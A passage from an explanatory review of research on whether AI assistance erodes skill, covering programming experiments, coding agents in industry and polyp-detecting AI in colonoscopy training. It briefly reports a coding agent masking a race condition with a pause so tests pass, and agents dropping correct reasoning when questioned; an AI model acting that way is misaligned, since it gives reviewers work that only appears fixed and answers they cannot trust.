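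The model fits the data, but Yao assumes it rather than testing it directly. The measure of AI use is also doubtful, because part of what it picks up may be a change in how people practise. Users who started competing between 2019 and mid-2021, before GitHub Copilot (an AI coding assistant) or ChatGPT came out, had much the same habits as later starters at the same stage of their careers. The shift was also absent on the easiest problems, where AI should have been most likely to get the answer right first time.

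The comparison between finalists and everyone else has other weaknesses. Finalists were more likely to stop practising on the site and drop out of the analysis (43% against 34%). When Yao loosened the inclusion rules, finalists with higher scores also improved less. The Codeforces ratings come from unsupervised contests in which people could use AI, so they aren't a clean measure of unaided skill. The contests at the university finals do measure it, but the result for recent entrants is based on only 67 people, each of whom shares a score with two teammates. A stronger teammate or a better coach could affect both how someone practises and how well the team does.

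### When AI help works as scaffolding

Teachers and researchers often recommend that students attempt a problem before getting help, get hints before answers, have the help withdrawn gradually, and take tests without it. The evidence for these recommendations is uneven.

Giving hints instead of answers has the most direct support, because the Turkish experiment compared the two using the same model. The results support using hints to avoid harm, but they don't show that students learn more with hints than from a textbook. Hints can also be too demanding for a beginner. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, which Fan describes, students given direct AI feedback on what to change had about three times the odds of revising their work compared with students given only prompts to reflect. Combining the two worked better than either alone. The Sierra Leonean results also suggest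 that weaker students may need something more direct than questions, at least at first.

The evidence for making students try first is weaker. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) came closest to testing it, with 334 university students preparing for an exam. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor throughout, and some could use the tutor only after a period of reading alone. Students with the tutor scored on average 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only the textbook, but students who had it from the start scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait. If the two tutor groups were about the same size, the gain over the textbook group was roughly 0.34 for students who had the tutor from the start and 0.13 for those who had to wait.

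One summary, *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, reports that students who had to wait for access to the AI sent a burst of questions as soon as they got it, while the others asked shorter questions as difficulties came up. This is a good reason not to make people read for a fixed time before they can ask anything. It doesn't show whether students should attempt a problem before seeing help with it, because reading a chapter differs from trying to solve a problem. Oreopoulos and colleagues came closer to testing this in a single Tennessee class, where they required some pupils to use an AI tutor after making a mistake. AI help improved accuracy on the next question, but the effect on a short test a week later was small and too imprecise to be sure of.

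Having the AI assess students' work is more promising than having it produce the work. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations. With this approach, learners must make an attempt before the AI can evaluate it. But the trial didn't compare feedback after an attempt with help beforehand, so it doesn't show that attempting the task first produced the gain.

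Schools need tests without AI to find out whether students have learned anything. Fan cites Rismanchian and colleagues' study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them. Their scores rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. It is less clear whether tests without AI make students practise properly. Yao points out that programmers may work harder because they know they will face a contest without AI, or the contest may select people who would have worked hard anyway. An exam in solving equations also doesn't show whether a student could spot an error in a chatbot's solution, which is closer to the job of supervising automation.

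No trial described here tested withdrawing AI help gradually, even though gradual withdrawal is part of the definition of scaffolding. The Turkish students had a chatbot during practice and no help in the exam, and nobody compared them with students whose hints became less frequent from one session to the next. The idea that AI help should fade as students improve is therefore still based on the theory of scaffolding and on experience with human tutors.

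## Programmers who learn with an AI assistant

New programmers usually start with small jobs, such as fixing simple bugs or adding minor features to software that more experienced colleagues designed. Microsoft executives Russinovich and Hanselman point out in *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI* that new programmers also learn a project's coding standards, architecture and testing tools this way. AI assistants can now do many of these jobs. Programmers at work also have less reason than students to do them unaided, because employers pay for finished software and rarely test what programmers can do without help.

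### An experiment with an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what programmers learn from a task when an assistant can do it for them. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python code at least once a week but had never used Trio. Trio is a library (a package of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a website.

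After a short warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the second was to write a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. All of them had instructions and examples and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked.

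Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin left out questions about writing code because people can easily correct faulty syntax with a web search or an AI query.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | About 50% | About 67% |
| Average time on the tasks | About 23 minutes | About 25 minutes |
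| Finished the second task in time | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Errors met while coding (median) | 1 | 3 |

The difference in quiz scores was 0.74 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in a hundred. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the unaided group. The two percentages come from a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that employs Tamkin and supported the research through its fellowship programme. The gap reported in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than the summary's 17, so the unaided average may have been closer to 65%.

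The difference in time was not statistically significant. Some people saved time by pasting the assistant's code, but others spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group finished significantly faster, partly because the unaided group kept struggling with ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main experiment, which probably removed some of the assistant's advantage. The assistant's effect on speed therefore depends a lot on how much of a task is routine.

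The gap in quiz scores was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, and the quiz had only a few questions of each type, so the measure is rough. But if the pattern is real, the gap is largest in a skill that supervisors of automation need, since they have to find the bugs in code that AI has written.

### How errors may have taught the unaided group

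Shen and Tamkin think the unaided group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error, 10 had the assistant.

Many of the errors were mistyped names, but others forced people to understand how Trio works. In asynchronous Python, calling a function doesn't run it straight away. It creates a coroutine, a job that doesn't start until the program runs it with the keyword "await". A programmer who forgets that keyword gets a warning that the coroutine never ran. Another common mistake is to call a function and pass Trio the resulting coroutine instead of the function itself. Fixing either error requires understanding the difference between a function and the coroutine it creates, which the quiz tested. People with the assistant met far fewer errors of this kind.

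Some people retyped the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it, which took longer, but they did no better on the quiz. Like a resident writing a discharge summary, a programmer probably learns from the reasoning rather than the typing.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. Shen and Tamkin controlled who had the assistant, but having it changed several things at once, including how many errors people met, how much code they wrote and how closely they had to read the instructions. People may also meet more errors because they know less. Within each group, people who spent longer actively coding tended to score lower, apparently because the more experienced programmers needed less time.

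### Six ways of using the assistant

From the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 people with the assistant into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Got code from the AI, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
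| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Weighted by the number of people, the first three patterns average 69% and the last three 33%. The 12 people who asked about concepts or explanations therefore did about as well as the people who had no AI. This does not establish that using an assistant this way is harmless for everyone.

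But participants chose how to use the AI assistant. Someone who already half understood asynchronous programming could ask a good question about it and manage without generated code, while someone who was lost had more reason to hand the task over. The 12 higher scorers may have been the stronger half of their group to begin with. If so, they should be compared with the stronger half of the unaided group, who probably scored well above 67%. Even the people who asked for explanations may then have learned less than they would have without AI.

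The groups are also tiny. The 86% comes from two people, and one unusually good performance could account for much of it. Yao points out that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of whether the harm was concentrated in particular patterns. Anthropic also acknowledges that this part of the analysis doesn't show cause and effect. To find out whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to assign some people to ask for them and others not to.

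### What a one-hour session can show

Participants took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they would remember a month later. The session lasted about an hour, and everyone received a flat $150 and was told to work as fast as possible. Programmers who needed Trio for their jobs would have more reason to learn it, though many would also have a deadline. The assistant, GPT-4o, dates from 2024 and answered questions in a chat window. A current coding agent can edit the files and run the program itself, which leaves the person with less to do. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, but they didn't test one.

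Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and only four of the 52 had three years' experience or less. Some of those years may have been at school or university, so a few participants may have been new to the profession, but hardly any were new to programming. The unaided group scored higher at every level of experience. The experiment is therefore good evidence about competent programmers learning a new tool, but much weaker evidence about whether a beginner who always works with AI will become competent.

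### Making beginners explain the code

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports an experiment that came closer to testing beginners and also controlled how participants used the AI. The 78 participants were undergraduates or recent graduates of coding bootcamps. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the toolkit they had to use.

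One group wrote the program by hand. Another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. A third group had the same AI, but had to explain how any sizeable piece of generated code worked before adding it. A second AI model scored each explanation from 1 to 5. Anyone who scored below 3 got guiding questions and had to try again.

Sankaranarayanan then switched the AI off and gave everyone 30 minutes to repair a fault. Of those who had used the AI freely, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those who had been required to explain its code. *Knowledge Markers* (2026), a paper on the design of programming courses, reports that 18 of the 26 people in the group without AI succeeded, so 31% failed. If the three groups were the same size, 20 people failed in the group with unrestricted AI, 10 in the group with compulsory explanations and 8 in the group without AI.

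Both AI groups had built better working programs than the unaided group, and the compulsory explanations made no detectable difference to program quality. This experiment is stronger evidence than the six patterns because people didn't choose whether to explain. It doesn't prove that the explaining itself helped, since the guiding questions may also have taught something and the procedure made people spend longer on the code. With 10 failures against 8, it also can't show whether beginners with compulsory explanations learned as much as those who worked by hand. Sankaranarayanan designed both the tool and the test, and nobody else seems to have tried the tool yet.

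### Students who worked with a coding agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that edits the user's code directly. They asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses in which each player places two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board. Half the students had the agent and could accept or reject its edits. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

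The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then did much worse, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a particular line changed. Most students seem to have known they understood less, but they still preferred the agent.

Next, both groups had 20 minutes to add features to their own websites using only the limited chatbot. They did about equally well, although the agent users had started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse. They seem to have lost most of the advantage of their better code because they understood it less well.

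This experiment differed slightly from Shen and Tamkin's in that it measured students' understanding of a particular website rather than a skill they could carry over to the next one. A student might forget the details of a program and still have become a better programmer. But people who maintain software do have to understand the program they are working on.

*AI Cosmos* (2026) comes closer to measuring lasting skill by testing learners on unfamiliar problems a week after training. It compares an ordinary assistant, an AI teacher and a system in which learners had to write, run and debug code themselves. Learners on the third system improved the most, whether they had started with high or low scores. However, the people who ran the test had also built that system. Every group also had AI, so the results can't show whether any of them learned more than they would have without it.

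### What happens over a whole course

The evidence on whether AI makes programmers learn less is more mixed in programming courses than in these experiments. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 estimates from ten studies with 1,069 participants, all school or university students. On average, those with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than those without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.47.

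Students who learned with an AI assistant scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than students taught without one when they could use AI in the final exam. When they couldn't, the two groups scored about the same on average, with a difference of −0.06 standard deviations and an interval from −0.36 to 0.24.

That average is much better than the loss Shen and Tamkin found. In a course lasting weeks, students also have lectures, textbooks and perhaps exercises without AI, so they have other chances to learn what the assistant did for them, unlike someone who spends only an hour with a new library. The ten studies varied widely, and six were not true experiments, so the average could easily include courses where AI did real harm and others where it helped. All were published by 2025, before most students had agents that could do a whole assignment.

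### How much code AI writes

At some leading companies, AI now writes most of the new code. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put Google's share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still have to approve the AI's code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Russinovich and Hanselman describe seven part-time engineers at Microsoft who built a preview of a new Office product in ten weeks, with AI generating 98% of its more than 110,000 lines of code.

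The share is lower elsewhere. In a survey by the software company Sonar, also reported by EconoTimes, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42% of their code in 2025. None of these figures measures how much of the thinking AI does. An engineer who writes 2% of the lines might still make most of the important decisions, or might approve the other 98% after a quick look.

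The Microsoft engineers spent their time setting goals, checking the results and fitting the pieces together. Checking has become a bottleneck in many companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. As a result, much of the gain did not carry through to the finished software.

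Reviewers may also understand less of the code they approve when AI wrote it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering managers, in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Forty-seven per cent said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the agents themselves had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Confidence is also only a rough guide to how many bugs reviewers miss.

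### Korean students and senior engineers

Experienced engineers can do this work with AI because they learned to program before it arrived. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) asked how the next generation will get that experience. In March 2026 they interviewed 14 people in South Korea for about 50 minutes each. Eight were students or recent graduates hoping to become software engineers, and six were engineers with at least six years in the industry. Yu and Moon labelled passages in the transcripts, grouped them into themes and looked for accounts that didn't fit.

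Most of the senior engineers said they now used AI for routine coding, debugging and documentation that they would once have given to juniors. A start-up founder had let many junior engineers go and noticed no effect on the company's output. "What can a junior engineer do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription?" he asked. He had started out doing this sort of work himself, writing code to order and debugging it every day.

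The students said they could now get good results without much struggle, and several worried about what they were missing. One got the same grade in two related courses, machine learning and deep learning, but felt he had learned much more in the first and had mainly become better at using GPT in the second. Another admitted to not knowing what to avoid, having only seen work done well. A senior engineer similarly said that knowing how work should not be done is what makes someone senior.

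Students also found it hard to avoid using AI. The student who had compared the two courses at first did his assignments without AI, but his classmates were using GPT and getting nearly perfect marks, so he gave in. Telling students to use AI less may not achieve much if their grades depend on competing with people who use it freely.

Yu and Moon also noticed that senior engineers and students saw the problem differently. Some senior engineers assumed that juniors could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, or that people who had grown up with it would be fine, but they still wanted to hire people with hands-on experience. The students doubted that they would get the chance to gain that experience.

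One senior engineer at a large company disagreed with the others. He thought juniors' work and what they learned from it hadn't changed much, except that AI was now available. Yu and Moon suggest that large firms with formal training may protect junior work better than start-ups do. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on one person's account.

Another engineer, at a mid-sized company, said her team keeps some small jobs for newcomers. The first might be adding a missing full stop to a live product, which AI could do faster. The newcomer makes the change, sends it to colleagues for review and sees it through to release. The jobs then get larger, until the team asks the newcomer to find a problem and solve it. This is close to how Lave's apprentice tailors started on hems and buttons.

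These interviews help explain how junior work might disappear, but they can't show how common that is or how much skill people lose. Yu and Moon found the participants through their own contacts and didn't test anyone's programming. None of the juniors had started a career in the industry, so the evidence about junior jobs comes mainly from their potential employers. Companies have also cut junior hiring for reasons other than AI.

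### The proposal for preceptors

Russinovich and Hanselman want companies to keep hiring juniors and accept that they will slow a team down at first. InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) describes their article as a peer-reviewed opinion piece in a computing journal. They propose pairing juniors with preceptors, senior engineers trained to mentor them on real products. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, explains that the idea comes from nursing.

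Each preceptor would have three to five juniors for at least a year. The juniors would help prompt the AI, debug its code and review its work, while the preceptor explained the reasoning behind each decision. The coding assistant would have a mode for learners, in which it asked questions before writing code, quizzed them on important decisions and kept track of their weaknesses. Preceptors could read the juniors' chat logs to see where they needed help.

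This would take a lot of senior engineers' time. Russinovich and Hanselman say that software teams have commonly had about ten juniors to each lead. At that ratio, a company with 30 juniors would have needed three leads, but it would need six to ten preceptors. AI has also increased senior engineers' output the most, so the company loses more work than it used to for every hour they spend teaching.

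Russinovich and Hanselman report no trial of the programme, and no company appears to have published results from one. Some evidence supports parts of it. Sankaranarayanan's compulsory explanations, which resemble the proposed learner mode, roughly halved the failure rate compared with unrestricted AI. But the article's model for that mode is Khan Academy's Khanmigo, which most pupils in the Tennessee trial seldom used. Junior programmers with deadlines may likewise turn the learner mode off.

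A preceptor who reads the chat logs could notice this, but juniors may then stop asking the assistant questions that make them look ignorant. Airlines have had a similar problem with flight data, and some pilots said managers used it to punish them. A company that tries preceptors would need to keep the logs out of performance reviews. It would also need to compare its juniors with similar ones who have ordinary mentoring, to find out whether a year of expensive teaching made them better at catching an agent's mistakes.

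### Whether reviewing is a different skill

Perhaps juniors don't need the old practice because the job has changed. Kohl and Carro argue in *When Code Becomes Abundant* (2026) that software engineering should now centre on stating clearly what a program should do, controlling its architecture and verifying the result, rather than on writing code. Programmers have given up manual skills before. Few now write the low-level instructions a processor carries out, because they write in languages like Python and other software translates their code.

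That translation is very reliable, though, and it starts from precise instructions. A coding agent starts from a request in ordinary language and may misinterpret it or produce a bad solution, so someone has to check the result. How much a junior still needs to know about code depends on what that checking involves.

Russinovich and Hanselman describe an agent that was trying to fix a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the timing of two processes. For example, two parts of a banking program might each add $10 to an account holding $100. The balance ends up at $120 if they take turns, but if both read the balance before either writes its result, both calculate $110 and one deposit is lost.

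The proper repair is to make each process wait until the other has finished. In the Microsoft example, the agent instead inserted a short pause, which can make a collision rarer but not impossible. The tests may then pass and a junior reviewer might approve the change, but the bug can return when the program is busy. To reject the change, a reviewer has to know that passing tests don't rule out a race condition and understand how the program is supposed to coordinate its processes. When someone challenged the agent, it admitted that its reasoning was wrong, but Russinovich and Hanselman warn that agents can also abandon correct reasoning when a user questions it. A reviewer who lacks this knowledge therefore can't make up for it by asking the agent whether it is sure.

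The fault in Sankaranarayanan's repair task was also a race condition. Most of the beginners who had used AI freely couldn't fix it, although they had just built a working program. Finding and fixing a fault requires more than rejecting a bad repair, but both depend on understanding why the program fails.

Reviewing code doesn't seem to teach that understanding as well as writing it does, at least in the short term. Balepur and colleagues found that students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions about their code correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted edits without looking. The groups had only seven and six students, respectively, and the careful reviewers had known more to begin with. Despite this advantage, the careful reviewers understood their code less well than the average student who wrote their own.

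Writing good instructions may depend on knowing code too. Most agent users copied the task requirements into their prompts, and they averaged 65% on the questions. The nine who translated the requirements into technical terms averaged 74%, though the two groups had almost the same background knowledge. The nine may have learned from translating, or they may already have been following the code more closely.

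Kohl and Carro are probably right about part of the job, since remembering exact syntax matters less than it did. Shen and Tamkin left it out of their quiz for that reason. Nobody in these experiments had lessons in reviewing code, and juniors might learn it faster from a course full of deliberately faulty code than from years of writing their own. The Berlin experiment with the simulated life-support system suggests that practice with a failing aid makes people check it more, but all the participants had first learned to find faults by hand.

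Companies could also leave more of the reviewing to AI. Anthropic's Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program, though that was probably true of many large programs before AI. One of the team's proposed changes went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which suggests that software did most of the reviewing. But if automated reviewers catch the simple bugs, people will be left with the subtle ones, and juniors will have had little practice on anything easier.

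## Doctors who learn colonoscopy with polyp-detecting AI

In colonoscopy, an examination of the large intestine, AI only spots growths on a screen, and the doctor does the rest. AI coding agents, by contrast, can do a junior programmer's whole task. Hospitals also routinely record how often doctors find these growths. Researchers can therefore switch the AI off and count how many doctors find alone, although most studies have counted only those found with its help.

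### What the software marks and what it leaves to the doctor

The doctor steers a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large intestine, then withdraws it slowly while inspecting the wall on a monitor. Guidelines recommend that the withdrawal take at least six minutes, and ideally nine or ten. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. "Polyp" is a broader term that also includes growths with little or no risk of cancer.

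*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a doctor can miss a polyp. The polyp may lie behind a fold and never appear on the screen, or it may appear without the doctor recognising it. The software helps only with the second problem, by analysing the camera's picture as the doctor watches and drawing a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

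The doctor still has to steer the scope, expose the whole wall of the colon, decide whether each box the software draws contains a polyp, and remove the polyps. The doctor also has to spot any polyp the software doesn't mark.

### How detection rates measure skill

The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Finding five adenomas in a patient raises the rate no more than finding one. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, cite research in which each additional percentage point was associated with about a 3% lower risk of a cancer appearing between examinations. The minimum rate for screening colonoscopies is 35% in American guidelines and 25% in European ones.

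The rate also depends on the patients. In a Polish study of 1,443 colonoscopies, doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. A doctor can therefore appear to improve just by seeing older patients.

Chance also affects a doctor's recorded rate. If the true rate is 30%, the standard error over 100 colonoscopies is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the recorded rate could easily be anywhere from 21% to 39%.

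AI makes a doctor's adenoma detection rate harder to interpret. Henry and East (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the rate predicts cancer probably because it reflects how carefully the doctor inspects the bowel. Software can raise the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas already in view, even if the doctor inspects no more carefully. A conference study reported by HMP Global Learning Network found fewer cancers 6 to 36 months after colonoscopy in the AI era (0.11% of patients, against 0.21% before), but other things may also have improved between the two periods.

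### What trainees find with the AI on

Altal and colleagues combined five randomised trials that included 3,158 patients. The doctors were trainees in four trials, and in the fifth they were practising independently but had done fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Finding in at least one place | With AI | Without AI | Pooled ratio (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any adenoma | 46.2% | 38.2% | 1.17 (1.07–1.29) | Moderate |
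| Adenoma in the right side of the bowel | 35.5% | 25.3% | 1.31 (1.14–1.50) | Low |
| Advanced adenoma | 9.0% | 9.3% | 0.97 (0.73–1.29) | Very low |

In the pooled trials, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by 6.9 percentage points, or one more patient for every 15 examined. Altal and colleagues rated the certainty as moderate because the doctors knew when the AI was on and may have tried harder. They also estimated that the ratio of detection with AI to detection without it could be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.46 in a future trial, so another hospital might see no benefit. Advanced adenomas, which are large or have more worrying tissue, were too rare for the trials to show whether AI helped doctors find them.

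Some of the gains for beginners were large. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* (Ho, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese trial in which novices missed 19% of adenomas with AI and 44% without it, while experts working without AI missed 27%. The novices' software also gave them feedback on how fast they were withdrawing the camera and how much of the bowel wall they had exposed, so polyp detection may not explain all of the improvement.

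Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*, found that Austrian trainees using AI had a detection rate of 42.9%, close to the 39.8% for experts using AI. Trainees in earlier years, without AI, had a rate of 21.5%. The estimate for trainees with AI is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 28.5% to 57.2%. Bernhofer and colleagues suggest that AI might let trainees work without constant supervision by a mentor at an earlier stage, but a hospital that allowed this would be relying on how trainees perform with AI.

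Trainees also have to judge the boxes the AI draws. In the Hong Kong trial in the meta-analysis, the rate of removing harmless growths was 52% with AI and 35% without. Some trainees may have accepted false alarms, as inexperienced mammogram readers did. However, removing a doubtful growth can be a reasonable precaution.

The results for experienced doctors vary more. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a gain regardless of skill in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. A German trial of 914 patients, reported by ReachMD, found no significant gain for experienced doctors in private practices.

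None of the five trials with less experienced doctors tested them later without AI.

### Thirteen doctors before, during and after AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more.

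The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue, but it includes polyps that aren't adenomas and depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
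| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors find polyps while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues report that the odds of finding a polyp were 1.43 times as high with AI as before it (confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84), after adjusting for the patients' age, sex and reason for the examination. The odds here are the number of colonoscopies that found a polyp divided by the number that didn't.

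Almost all of the gain these doctors seem to have kept once the AI was gone can be explained by a change in who did the colonoscopies. The group's detection rate was 31.9% at the start and 36.3% in the last phase, which suggests they kept more than half of the gain. But the three doctors with the lowest starting rates, out of seven, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the better detectors did a larger share. If each doctor had gone back to exactly their original rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. When Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03.

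That result is too imprecise to rule out a change. The confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 1.34, which corresponds to a final rate of about 27% to 39%. The inexperienced doctors could have lost five percentage points or kept nearly everything they gained. By the standard formula, a study needs almost 1,400 colonoscopies per phase for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. The inexperienced group did fewer than 700 in each phase.

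The patients also changed. Those in the last phase were older (a median of 61 years against 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, which was associated with finding fewer polyps in this trial. Both changes should have raised the detection rate, and the ratio of 1.03 apparently doesn't adjust for either, so they could have masked a small loss of skill.

The study also had no group of inexperienced doctors who worked without AI throughout. The last phase came about 17 months after the first on average, and the doctors might have improved in that time without AI. If so, by finishing where they started, they did worse than they would have with ordinary training. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' rates levelled off after the first 300 colonoscopies, so the expected improvement may have been small, but only a comparison group could show whether it was.

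The experienced doctors' detection rate was no higher with the AI than before it, and about the same afterwards. The odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), so their rate could have fallen by up to about five points. Some of the doctors disliked the software's alert sound, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that experienced doctors were less willing to use its help. Doctors who pay little attention to the software's boxes probably won't become dependent on them, so this is a weak test of deskilling.

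### Six Polish doctors who trained with or without AI

Orzeszko and colleagues got a much more encouraging result. They reviewed the records of six doctors in Poland who had each completed at least 500 colonoscopies with a mentor. Three had trained with AI and three without. The researchers compared each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI.

The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for those who had trained without it. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flatter and often hard to see. They took about nine minutes to withdraw the scope, compared with eight for the other group, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of patients.

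This is the most direct evidence that AI can train a doctor's perception. Beginners trained with the AI for hundreds of procedures, and the researchers compared their unaided skill with that of people who had trained without it. The longer withdrawals suggest that the AI-trained doctors may also have learned to search more patiently. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training taught them to look more closely.

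The comparison rests on only six doctors, three trained with AI and three without. The published confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points, accounts for variation among the 6,000 patients but not among the doctors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so one unusually observant doctor in a group of three could produce a gap of five points. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed all three of the others, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The researchers also didn't assign doctors to training at random or test them beforehand, so the AI group may have been more observant or had better mentors from the start.

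A larger Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed doctors for three years at a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms, where they worked both with and without it. Those who started with a detection rate of at least 25% got better at unaided colonoscopy, while those who started lower neither improved nor declined.

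The stronger doctors might have improved over three years without any AI, and the study left out novices. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also points out that the study's research team included developers of the software. If the AI did help, it helped people who were already good at the task, as the AI tutor in Sierra Leone did.

Henry and East note that, in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer in 31 of the patients they examined without AI but in only 16 of an equal number examined with it. Henry and East suggest that the boxes may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged 21 millimetres across, so doctors were unlikely to overlook them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the study hadn't measured. An unmeasured difference seems the likelier explanation,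 but a trainee's detection rate could still rise while they got worse at finding the growths that matter most.

### Nineteen experienced doctors who found less without AI

The study that made deskilling a prominent worry in medicine also came from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covered 19 doctors at four centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, using it on some days and not on others.

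The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds.

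The fall varied greatly between centres. The later rates here come from subtracting the published early counts from the totals.

| Centre | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived, unaided | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

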